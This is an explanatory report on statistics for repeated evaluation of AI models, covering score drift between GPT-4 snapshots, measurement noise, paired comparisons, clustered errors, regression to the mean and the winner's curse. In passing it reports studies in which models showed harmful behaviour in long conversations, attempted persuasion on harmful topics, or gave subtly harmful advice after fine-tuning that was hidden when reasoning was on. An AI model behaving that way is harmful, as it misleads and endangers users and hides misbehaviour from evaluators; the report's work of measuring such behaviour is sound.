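# Regression to the mean and trend estimation in repeated evaluation of AI models

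## What does it mean for a model's behaviour to change between versions?

Repeated evaluation of AI models means giving the same test to successive versions of a model and comparing the scores. Developers of large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, release new versions every few months, and a difference between two scores is the usual evidence that a model has become safer, more truthful or more able. Part of any such difference is noise, because a model seldom scores the same twice even when nobody has altered it. When evaluators single out a behaviour because its score was unusually bad, its next score tends to be better even if the developer did nothing about it. Unusually good scores tend to be followed by worse ones for the same reason, and statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Trend estimation means using many noisy scores to work out where a model,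 a family of models or the whole field is heading.

### The 2023 study of GPT-4

In 2023 OpenAI offered two dated snapshots of GPT-4, from March and June, through its API, the interface that other programs use to query a model. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou put the same questions to both snapshots and to two snapshots of the older GPT-3.5. On one task, judging whether a number is prime, the March snapshot of GPT-4 was right 84% of the time and the June snapshot 51%. Journalists wrote headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

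Those two percentages come from a revised edition of October 2023. Price (2024), in *Journal Article*, recorded its publication in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The first edition, from July, showed a larger drop. It used 500 numbers, all of them prime, and GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

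Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based their objection on that fact. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), they tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that the scores reversed, because the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June GPT-4 almost always answered "composite". On a list of primes, a program can score 100% without doing any arithmetic by always answering "prime", while always answering "composite" scores zero. They interpreted the results as a change in GPT-4's default answer between March and June rather than a lost ability, since both snapshots were equally bad at recognising primes.

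Narayanan and Kapoor's critique addresses the first edition. For the revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added 500 composites, so that giving the same answer every time scores 50%. The June result of 51.1% fits the objection very well, since the June snapshot called nearly every number composite, but the March result of 84.0% fits it less well, because a constant answer cannot reach that score. The choice of composites may explain the March result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew theirs uniformly from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and many of these are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30 from their own sample to rule out these easy cases. A model that answers "prime" unless it notices a small factor would do well on the uniform sample and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

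The prompt also told the models to think step by step, which the March snapshot did and the June snapshot mostly did not. Without that instruction the two scored 59.6% and 51.0%, so most of the March lead depended on the written steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this difference but doubted its importance, because in the transcripts GPT-4 listed the divisors to check and then never checked them. They distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. The study gives strong evidence that behaviour changed but little evidence that capability did. A change in behaviour alone may still have caused problems for companies whose software relied on the March snapshot.

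| GPT-4 test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes (first edition) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites, step-by-step prompt | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| The same 1,000 numbers, no step-by-step prompt | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Code that runs exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

### Versions, rounds, items and units

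A *version* is one fixed release of a model, tested under stated settings. GPT-4's March and June snapshots are two versions. A product name does not identify a version, since a provider can put a new model behind an old name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 through the same API, one from August 2025 and one from October. In August, harmful behaviours in long conversations outweighed good ones by about ten to one. In October, good behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar ratio. The comparison calls for some caution because a different team produced the August figures. But the older ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both tests, and a difference in procedure would probably have changed its scores too. Google changed the model behind its Gemini service twice during work on *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models try to persuade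 people on harmful topics. In some categories, including physical violence, the newest of three snapshots made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones.

An *evaluation round* is one occasion on which evaluators test a set of model versions. An *item* is a single prompt or task in a test, such as "Is 17077 prime?". The *unit* is the item, behaviour or whole model whose change the evaluator wants to estimate. When evaluators measure the same units in several rounds, the data form a *panel*.

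In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) built an early panel of this kind. From 5 March 2023 they sent the same 1,000 questions to ChatGPT three times a day and averaged the three results. One of their measures, the word overlap between ChatGPT's answers and reference answers, averaged 0.282 until 23 March, then about 0.296 until late June, then 0.246 until October. It hardly moved within the last two periods. They attributed the jumps to OpenAI replacing the model behind the API name. Comparing two days in May would have shown almost no change, while comparing a day in early June with one in July would have shown a large change, so two rounds alone are weak evidence of how the score changed between them.

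### Observed scores and true scores

Psychologists have long separated a test result into two parts:

observed score = true score + error

The *true score* is the average score we would get by repeating the same measurement endlessly. *Measurement error* is the observed score minus the true score. Classical test theory, the standard model, assumes that errors average zero and do not correlate with true scores. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that most AI evaluations rely on this theory without stating it.

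In the technical sense used here, a true score belongs to a particular measurement, with its items, prompts, grader and settings, and includes the effect of any flaw that every repetition shares. If Chen, Zaharia and Zou had repeated their first test a thousand times, the June snapshot would presumably still have scored close to 2.4%, because the list would still have contained only primes. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore concerns what the true score measures, not measurement error, and more repetitions would not have answered it.

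Across a set of units, true scores differ. Their variance is the *between-unit variance*, written σ², and the variance of the measurement error is δ². Because errors do not correlate with true scores, the two add up, and observed scores have variance σ² + δ². *Reliability* is the share of the observed variance that is true variance:

λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²)

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, explains that a reliability of 0.7 means 70% of the variance reflects true differences and 30% is measurement error. Psychologists conventionally treat values above 0.7 as acceptable.

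Reliability depends on the units being measured as well as on the test. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked Meta's open model Llama 3 each of 2,000 exam questions ten times and found a reliability of 0.97 for the share of correct answers per question. Llama 3 got 906 of the questions wrong every time and 524 right every time. Because the questions' scores differ so widely, σ² is large and noise is a small part of the total variance. Ten repetitions of a set of questions of nearly equal difficulty would give a much lower reliability, even though no single question's score would be noisier.

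### Three questions about change

A change in behaviour can mean a change in one behaviour of one model, in separate items or behaviours within a model, or in a family of models or the field as a whole. Assessing each kind of change requires different data.

Comparing two versions on one test can be enough to show that one behaviour of one model has changed, if the evaluator also knows how much an unchanged version's answers vary when the test is repeated. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this variation on a survey of 1,506 opinion questions. Between the March and June versions, 27% of GPT-3.5's opinions changed. When asked the same questions twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8% of them and the June version to 7.0%, so randomness accounts for only a small part of the 27%. The result does not generalise to other models or behaviours. On the same survey, the share of questions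 GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, mostly because it began declining to give opinions, while GPT-3.5 answered slightly more questions than before.

A model's average score can also change little while many of its answers change. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different in June. It went from right to wrong on at most 8.2% of the questions and from wrong to right on at most 4.0%. To find out which questions a model got better or worse at, an evaluator needs many questions and must repeat each one enough times to judge it separately. Cacioli did this for two pairs of small open models. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points. After allowing for noise, he found that the newer model did better on 11.0% of the questions and worse on 10.3%. From Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average rose by 2.8 points, and the newer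 model did better on 15.3% of the questions and worse on 12.7%. The Qwen losses are weaker evidence of a real decline on those questions than they look, because Cacioli got similar counts when he shuffled the version labels at random.

To learn whether a whole family or the field is changing, evaluators need to test more versions, because adding prompts for one pair of models only makes the comparison of that pair more precise. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, using the same 200 items per benchmark for every model. That gave 40 steps from one generation to the next. The average step, ignoring its direction, was 8.0 points, compared with 2.2 points in a simulation where no model changed, and 47.5% of the steps were declines. The models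 therefore changed considerably, but not in a consistent direction. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Yi's published scores rose by about 7 points per generation and Qwen's fell by about 3. Scores on a single benchmark were more erratic. Qwen's truthfulness score went from 42.5% to 51.3% and then to 24.7%, so the apparent trend depends on which two generations are compared. All twelve models are small, and most of the benchmarks are adapted variants of the originals, so these results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

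### Changes that do not come from the model

A score can also change because the test, the grader or the settings differ, or because the model happened to give different answers this time. The primes example shows how the choice of items can affect a score. The clearest example of a grader's effect in the GPT-4 study is the code task, which consists of 50 easy programming problems with the instruction to return only code. In June GPT-4 began to wrap its programs in formatting marks, and only 10% of them ran and passed the tests, down from 52%. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the marks from the same June answers, 70% passed. The first scoring rule measures whether GPT-4 followed the instruction, which it did less often in June, and the second measures whether it solved the problem, which it did more often. An evaluator who switched rules between rounds would have reported a change partly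 caused by the switch.

AI models now do much of the grading, and they make mistakes. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a grader's biases largely cancel in a comparison as long as they are the same for both versions. The exception is a change that the grader cannot detect at all.

Test settings can hide a real change in a model's behaviour or create the appearance of one. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the copies' answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Anyone who tested with reasoning on in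 one round and off in the next could mistake the effect of the setting for a change between versions.

The wording of a question is also a setting. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that a "yes" combines a verdict, a word and a position on the page, and that a model may favour any of the three. Huang asked ten recent models about moral dilemmas in matched forms ("do you approve?", "do you oppose?") and varied the order and labels of the options. The largest inconsistency, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, came almost entirely from the word and its position. The prime-number test has the same ambiguity. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the model's default answer as changing from "prime" to "composite", while Kapoor, speaking to Scientific American, described the change as from "yes" to "no". When every question has the form "Is this number prime?",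 both descriptions fit the same answers. Also asking "Is this number composite?" would have distinguished them.

Results vary even when the test, grader and settings all stay fixed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs of one version give different answers. Kaplan gives the example of a study in which a model's rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. Whether that is a change depends on how much two runs of the model before that training would have differed. He measures this by drawing two independent samples from the same model and comparing them as if they came from two versions.

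## How noisy is a single evaluation score?

When a score is a failure rate, an evaluator can estimate its noise from a single run, using only the rate and the number of prompts.

### The standard error of a failure rate

Suppose a model fails each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, and an evaluator counts a failure as 1 and a pass as 0. A single answer averages p. It lies 1−p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1−p, so its variance is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of failures in n answers has variance np(1−p). Turning that count into a rate means dividing by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an observed rate and p:

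standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

With p = 20% and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12% to 28%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. His paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so the standard error measures how far the score may be from the average over the whole pool.

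The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty, often dramatically, in tests with fewer than a few hundred items. At 20 failures in 100 the error is small, since the Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, runs from 13% to 29%. The problem is bigger when failures are rare. If a model passes all 100 prompts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model that fails 3% of the time would pass all 100 about once in twenty attempts.

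### Prediction noise and data noise

The 4 points combine two kinds of luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls them *prediction noise*, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which arises because the test contains these questions and not others of the same kind. Their variances add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

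If p_i is the probability of failure on prompt i and p is the average of these probabilities, the data variance is the average of (p_i − p)², the prediction variance is the average of p_i(1−p_i), and they sum to p(1−p). On a set of 100 prompts, a model with a 20% chance of failing each prompt has only prediction noise, and its score will move by about 4 points from run to run. If a model always fails 20 of the prompts and never fails the other 80, it has only data noise. It will score exactly 20% on every run, but a fresh set of 100 prompts could easily have given 16% or 24%.

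Rerunning a test on the same questions therefore measures only prediction noise. That is enough for someone who cares only about those questions, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. But most evaluators want to measure a wider ability or tendency. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for testing AI agents, for basing their confidence intervals on reruns.

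*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how large the gap can be. It reports five runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 computer-use tasks. The average score, counting partial credit, was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Astra fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. On average, it fully solved 87.2% of the tasks, for which the formula gives a standard error of 4.7 points with 50 tasks. Nearly all of this error is data noise, because Astra's result on almost every task was the same in each run.

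Other systems are less consistent. In *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026), ten small or inexpensive models each searched source code for 95 known security flaws four times. When a model found a flaw at least once, it missed the same flaw in at least one other pass 62% of the time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of coding agents under each of twelve configurations on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one configuration, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, while the formula gives 2.2. Squaring the two figures suggests that prediction noise made up about a quarter of the total variance. The share was about half for DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% in another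 configuration. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of these shares.

Evaluators sometimes try to remove prediction noise by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero, partly because the software that runs large models does not always do its arithmetic in the same order. Setting the temperature to zero also changes what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its normal temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller points out that if a model answers each true-or-false question correctly with some probability between 0 and 1, temperature zero rounds that probability to 0 or 1. In his example, this removes the prediction noise but triples the data variance, which collecting more answers to the same questions cannot reduce.

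### Comparing two models on the same questions

A difference between two scores contains the noise of both. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of 3.9 points. The difference between two such scores has twice the variance of either one, so its standard error is 3.9 × √2, or 5.5 points. The difference has to exceed 1.96 times that, about 11 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

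This calculation ignores the fact that both models answered the same problems. A *paired comparison* subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and works out the variance of those differences:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When the models tend to get the same questions wrong, the covariance is positive and the difference is less noisy. If both scores have the same variance and their correlation across questions is r, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a fraction r. (Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, gives a reduction of one third, but the variances and covariance he lists give one half.) Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests. Correlations in that range make the standard error of a difference 16% to 45% smaller without adding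 questions.

Averaging several answers to each question reduces the noise further. With K answers per question, the prediction variance falls to 1/K of its size while the data variance stays as it was. Wang's rounded figures for HumanEval show the effect of each step:

| Comparison of two models on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
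| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging work well together because pairing removes much of the data noise and averaging reduces the prediction noise. Pairing reduces data noise because both models answer the same hard questions, but it leaves the prediction noise because their random choices are unrelated. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the prediction noise left in a paired difference usually exceeds the data noise. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ in tests of harmful or dishonest behaviour.

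If a model's failure rate on 100 prompts falls from 20% to 12% in a new version, the 8-point drop is not statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, where the threshold is about 10 points. A paired comparison uses the fact that both versions answered the same prompts. If their results on individual prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the threshold falls to about 7 points and the drop is significant.

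A true difference must be larger than these thresholds to be detected reliably. If it exactly equals the threshold, the result will be significant only about half the time, because noise is as likely to lower the observed difference as to raise it. To be detected in 80% of attempts, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 15 points for the unpaired HumanEval comparison. Conversely, averaging over enough repetitions can make a difference significant even if few users would notice it. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 61% chance.

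### Questions that come in groups

The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption because they include several questions about one text or one problem translated into several languages. A model that misreads a text tends to get all the questions about it wrong, so a second question about the same text adds less information than a question about a new one.

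*Clustered standard errors* correct for this. For every pair of questions in the same group, they add a term to the ordinary variance. To get the term, subtract the average score from each question's score, multiply the two differences, and divide by n². The term is positive when the model gets both questions right or both wrong. If all groups have the same size m and two questions in a group have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose an evaluator builds a test of 100 prompts by writing 20 scenarios in five wordings each. If the correlation between wordings of the same scenario is 0.5, the variance triples, and the standard error at a 20% failure rate rises from 4 points to 6.9.

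Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, the ratio was 1.10.

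Applying the correction requires knowing which questions belong together. This is easy for translations and paraphrases. Kaplan handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when he estimates uncertainty. But collections of adversarial prompts often contain unlabelled near-copies. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group such prompts automatically by similarity of meaning and estimate the scores and the groups together. This reduced the error in their performance estimates by 4% to 73%. Rerunning a test cannot show this problem, because the near-copies are in every run.

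### Overdispersion in repeated runs

If an agent runs K times on one task and each run succeeds independently with probability p, the number of successes follows a *binomial* distribution with variance Kp(1−p). Statisticians call data *overdispersed* when they vary more than this. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek (2026) found strong overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools.

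Their starting point is the *Rasch model*, which psychologists use for exams. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and the difference between the two determines the probability of success, p. Buran and Čadek then replace the binomial distribution with a *beta-binomial* one, in which the probability that applies to a set of runs is itself random. It averages p but varies around it, and a number κ, the concentration, controls how closely it stays to p. In the usual form of this model the variance of the number of successes is

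Kp(1−p) × (1 + (K−1)/(κ+1))

The last factor is close to 1 when κ is very large, and the distribution is then nearly binomial. When κ is small, runs of the same agent on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For example, with p = 50% and five runs, the chance that all five results are the same is 6% under the binomial distribution and 33% with κ = 2.

The beta-binomial model fitted both tests much better. It ranked the agents almost identically, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995 between the methods, but it showed that the standard approaches substantially underestimate uncertainty. Agents with similar scores are therefore harder to tell apart than the standard error bars imply.

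Bjarnason and colleagues' agents, by contrast, varied less from run to run than the binomial formula predicts. The two results are compatible because they are measured against different expected scores. Buran and Čadek's model predicts each result from one ability and one difficulty, so it misses an agent's strengths on particular tasks. An agent that happens to be good at a certain task may succeed five times out of five when the model predicts three. That counts as overdispersion, but the agent's next run will probably succeed too, so its overall score need not be any noisier. A server fault that spoils every run on one afternoon also counts as overdispersion, and it does make the overall score noisier. Evaluators can distinguish the two explanations by spreading the runs over several days, but not from a single batch, because strengths persist and faults mostly do not.

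### Estimating δ² by running one version several times

The variance of the measurement error, δ², is an input to most of the methods for studying change, including the correction of slopes for noise in the first score. An evaluator can estimate it by testing one version repeatedly:

1. Choose one version and fix its settings. Run the same n prompts K times, and keep the result for every prompt in every run.
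2. For each prompt, calculate the share of runs in which the model failed, f. The estimated variance of a single answer to that prompt is f(1−f) × K/(K−1). The last factor corrects for the small number of runs.
3. Average these variances over all prompts to get the prediction variance. Dividing it by n gives the error variance of one run on these fixed prompts.
4. Calculate the variance of f from prompt to prompt. Part of this is leftover prediction noise, so subtract the prediction variance divided by K. The remainder is the data variance.
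5. If the score has to stand for a wider pool of prompts, add the data variance to the prediction variance before dividing by n.

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts four times each. It passes 70 prompts in every run, fails 10 in every run, and fails 20 in two of the four runs, so its average failure rate is 20%. Each of the 20 unstable prompts has an estimated variance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 4/3 = 0.333 and the other 80 have zero variance, so the prediction variance, averaged over all 100 prompts, is 0.067. Dividing by 100 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points for one run on these prompts. The variance of f is 0.110, and subtracting 0.067/4 leaves a data variance of 0.093. The prediction and data variances add up to 0.16, which equals p(1−p), so the total standard error is again 4 points.

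The right value of δ² depends on what the evaluator means by the true score. It is 6.7 squared points if the true score is the failure rate on these 100 prompts, and 16 if it is the failure rate on all prompts of this kind. An evaluator with only one answer per prompt cannot separate the two parts of the variance and has to use p(1−p)/n, which may be too large for a comparison on unchanged prompts.

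The average of the four runs, as an estimate for the wider pool, has a standard error of 3.3 points. Treating the 400 answers as 400 separate prompts would wrongly give 2.0 points. Further repetitions would never bring the standard error below the 3.1 points that come from data noise.

Published results often give only one overall score per run. The variance of those scores also estimates δ² for fixed questions, but much less precisely than results for individual questions do. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five random answers each, the estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents speed up existing software, gives scores from three runs for each of eight agents. xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 27.5%, 26.0% and 24.9%. The squared distances from the mean add up to 3.4, and dividing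 by K − 1 = 2 gives a variance of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.7 to 8 points.

Pooling the agents gives a better estimate of the noise if their noise is similar. Their standard deviations range from 0.6 to 3.9 points, a spread that could arise by chance with three runs each. Averaging the eight variances gives δ² ≈ 6.0, a standard deviation of 2.4 points, with a plausible range of roughly 1.8 to 3.7. The variance of the eight agents' average scores is 55.7. Subtracting 6.0/3 for the noise left in an average of three runs gives σ² ≈ 53.7, so the reliability of a single run is 53.7/(53.7 + 6.0), or about 0.90. Reliability is this high because the agents' scores range from 12% to 36%. Three agents with averages between 18% and 21% changed order between runs, and successive versions of one model often score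 at least that close together.

A test with a single task can't average out noise across tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of an agent and a model. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

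### What each kind of repetition covers

An estimate of δ² includes only noise from sources that vary between repetitions. The *seed*, the number that starts a computer's random choices, is the easiest source to vary, and many evaluators vary only the seed.

| What the evaluator repeats | Noise it covers | Noise it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts with new seeds | The model's random choices | Choice of prompts, wording, grader |
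| The same questions in new wordings | Wording and the model's random choices | Choice of questions, grader |
| The same answers with another grader | Disagreement between graders | Everything about the model and the prompts |
| New prompts of the same kind | Choice of prompts and the model's random choices | Grader, and any style of wording that all the prompts share |

Repeated tests on a company's servers may also pick up changes the company makes to its system. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka kept the model names the same but could not control the software behind them, so their figures include the effects of any changes the providers made during the runs.

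*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much each source contributes. Three AI graders judged 141 answers from four leading models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, under varied wordings of the grading instructions. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Graders' disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and their different reactions to the wording added 12.4%. Variation between repeats of the same grading call contributed less than 0.5%, so an evaluator who only repeated the grading would have missed almost all of the error. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of graders, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and wording for less than 3%.

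More prompts do not solve a grader problem. In simplified form, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

questions/N + wordings/W + graders/M + interactions + repeats/(N × W × M × R)

Each word stands for the variance from that source, and N, W, M and R are the numbers of questions, wordings, graders and repeats. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 leaves the wording and grader terms unchanged. The grader term matters less when the same grader scores both versions, because its constant bias cancels. But disagreements about particular answers remain, because the new version gives new answers.

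Messing recommends running a small pilot study that varies every factor, then spending more on whichever factor contributes most to the noise. For the safety benchmark, using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three graders and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduced the error by only another 5%.

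## Why do extreme scores move back towards the average?

In the 1880s the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of adults with the average height of their parents. Both generations had the same mean, 68.2 inches, according to Bland and Altman's *Statistic Notes* (1994). Unusually tall parents had tall children, but on average the children were closer to the mean than their parents. Galton estimated that children deviated from the mean by about two thirds as much as their parents, so parents 3 inches above the mean had children about 2 inches above it on average. Unusually tall children also had parents who were, on average, closer to the mean. Each generation still had its own very tall and very short people, so heights were not becoming more uniform.

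An unusual height is partly due to causes that parents do not pass on to their children. Similarly, an unusual test score is partly due to measurement error, which a second test does not repeat.

### The expected second score

Suppose an evaluator observes a score x for one unit from a set whose true scores average μ. The best straight-line prediction of the unit's true score from x has a slope equal to the covariance of the true score and x, divided by the variance of x. Errors do not correlate with true scores, so the covariance equals the variance of the true scores, σ², and the variance of x is σ² plus the error variance, δ². The slope is therefore σ²/(σ² + δ²), which is the reliability λ.

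If nobody alters the unit, a second test has the same true score and a new error, which averages zero whatever the first error was. The expected second score is therefore the same as the expected true score:

expected second score = μ + λ(x − μ)

The rest of the deviation, (1 − λ)(x − μ), is the error that the first score probably contained. High scores contain positive errors on average because good luck helped make them high. With no noise, λ is 1 and the second score equals the first. If all units have the same true score, λ is 0 and the best prediction is μ, however extreme the first score was. When true scores and errors both follow bell curves, the straight line gives the exact expected second score. Otherwise it is the best linear approximation.

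### One unchanged model tested twice

Suppose an evaluator tests a model for 40 undesirable behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing sources, with 100 prompts for each. The mean failure rate is 20%. The true rates have a standard deviation σ of 5 points, so most behaviours lie between 10% and 30%. The measurement error δ is 4 points, the standard error of a 20% failure rate on 100 prompts. (The error is slightly larger for behaviours with higher rates, but allowing for this would change λ by less than 0.01.) Then

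λ = 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61

and the observed rates have a standard deviation of √41, or 6.4 points.

If a behaviour has an observed failure rate of 30%, the evaluator should expect a rate of 20 + 0.61 × 10 = 26.1% on a second test with fresh prompts. The second result will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 5 points, so roughly one such behaviour in five will fail more than 30% of the time on the second test.

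Evaluators often follow up a whole group of bad scores. Barnett and colleagues (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, give a formula for a group that an investigator selects because its first scores lie beyond a cut-off c. In this report's notation it is

expected regression = δ²/√(σ² + δ²) × C(z), where z = (c − μ)/√(σ² + δ²)

C(z) is the average of the part of a standard bell curve that lies beyond z, and it equals the height of the curve at z divided by the area beyond z. For the worst quarter of the behaviours, the cut-off is a failure rate of 24.3%, z is 0.67 and C(z) is 1.27. These behaviours average 20 + 1.27 × 6.4 = 28.1% in the first round, and the formula gives a regression of 16/6.4 × 1.27 = 3.2 points, so their expected average in the second round is 25.0%. The model would appear to improve by 3.2 points on these behaviours even though nobody had changed it, which makes it hard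 to judge whether repairs aimed at bad scores worked.

| Group chosen on the first round | First round | Expected second round | Apparent change (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 31.2% | 26.9% | −4.4 points |
| Worst quarter | 28.1% | 25.0% | −3.2 points |
| Worst half | 25.1% | 23.1% | −2.0 points |
| All 40 behaviours | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| Best quarter | 11.9% | 15.0% | +3.2 points |

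The average over all 40 behaviours does not regress, and neither would the average of a group chosen at random. The worst ten behaviours in the second round again average about 28%, and five or six of them will usually have been among the worst ten in the first round.

Using more prompts reduces the effect. With 400 prompts per behaviour, δ is 2 points and the worst quarter's expected regression is 0.9 points. Reusing the same prompts also makes the scores regress less, because the second run repeats any bad luck in the choice of prompts. In the earlier example of a model that answered 100 prompts four times, only 6.7 of the 16 squared points of error came from the model's random choices. If that holds for all 40 behaviours, a second run on the same prompts would lower the worst quarter's average by only about 1.3 points. The other 1.9 points, which come from an unlucky choice of prompts,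 would remain in the second run's average.

### The best of several attempts

Developers often test several candidates and keep the one with the best score. The winner's score is then too good on average, and statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive its size from the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve, written κ. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. If the candidates' errors are independent,

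expected overstatement = δ²/√(σ² + δ²) × κ

This is Barnett and colleagues' formula with κ in place of C(z). Here σ is the spread of the candidates' true scores, which is often small because the candidates are variants of one model. Suppose a developer tests 16 candidates on 100 prompts each, and their true failure rates average 20% with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Then δ is 4 points and λ is 0.06. The lowest observed failure rate will be about 12.7%, but that candidate's true rate will average about 19.6%.

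Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, a model produced four new versions of its instruction, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the instructions selected in the first generation gained an average of 9.1 points more on those questions than on 600 unseen ones. Their formula, adjusted for the rule that the winner had to beat the current instruction, predicted 9.0, though it was several points off on individual tasks. The systems reused the same questions in every generation, so the errors could build up. By the end, the score on the 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

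A single candidate can have the same problem if the developer keeps it only when it looks better. Suppose a change makes a model 4 points worse, and the standard error of the measured difference is also 4 points. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the average error is 1.53 × 4 = 6.1 points, so the change appears to be a gain of 2.1 points on average.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

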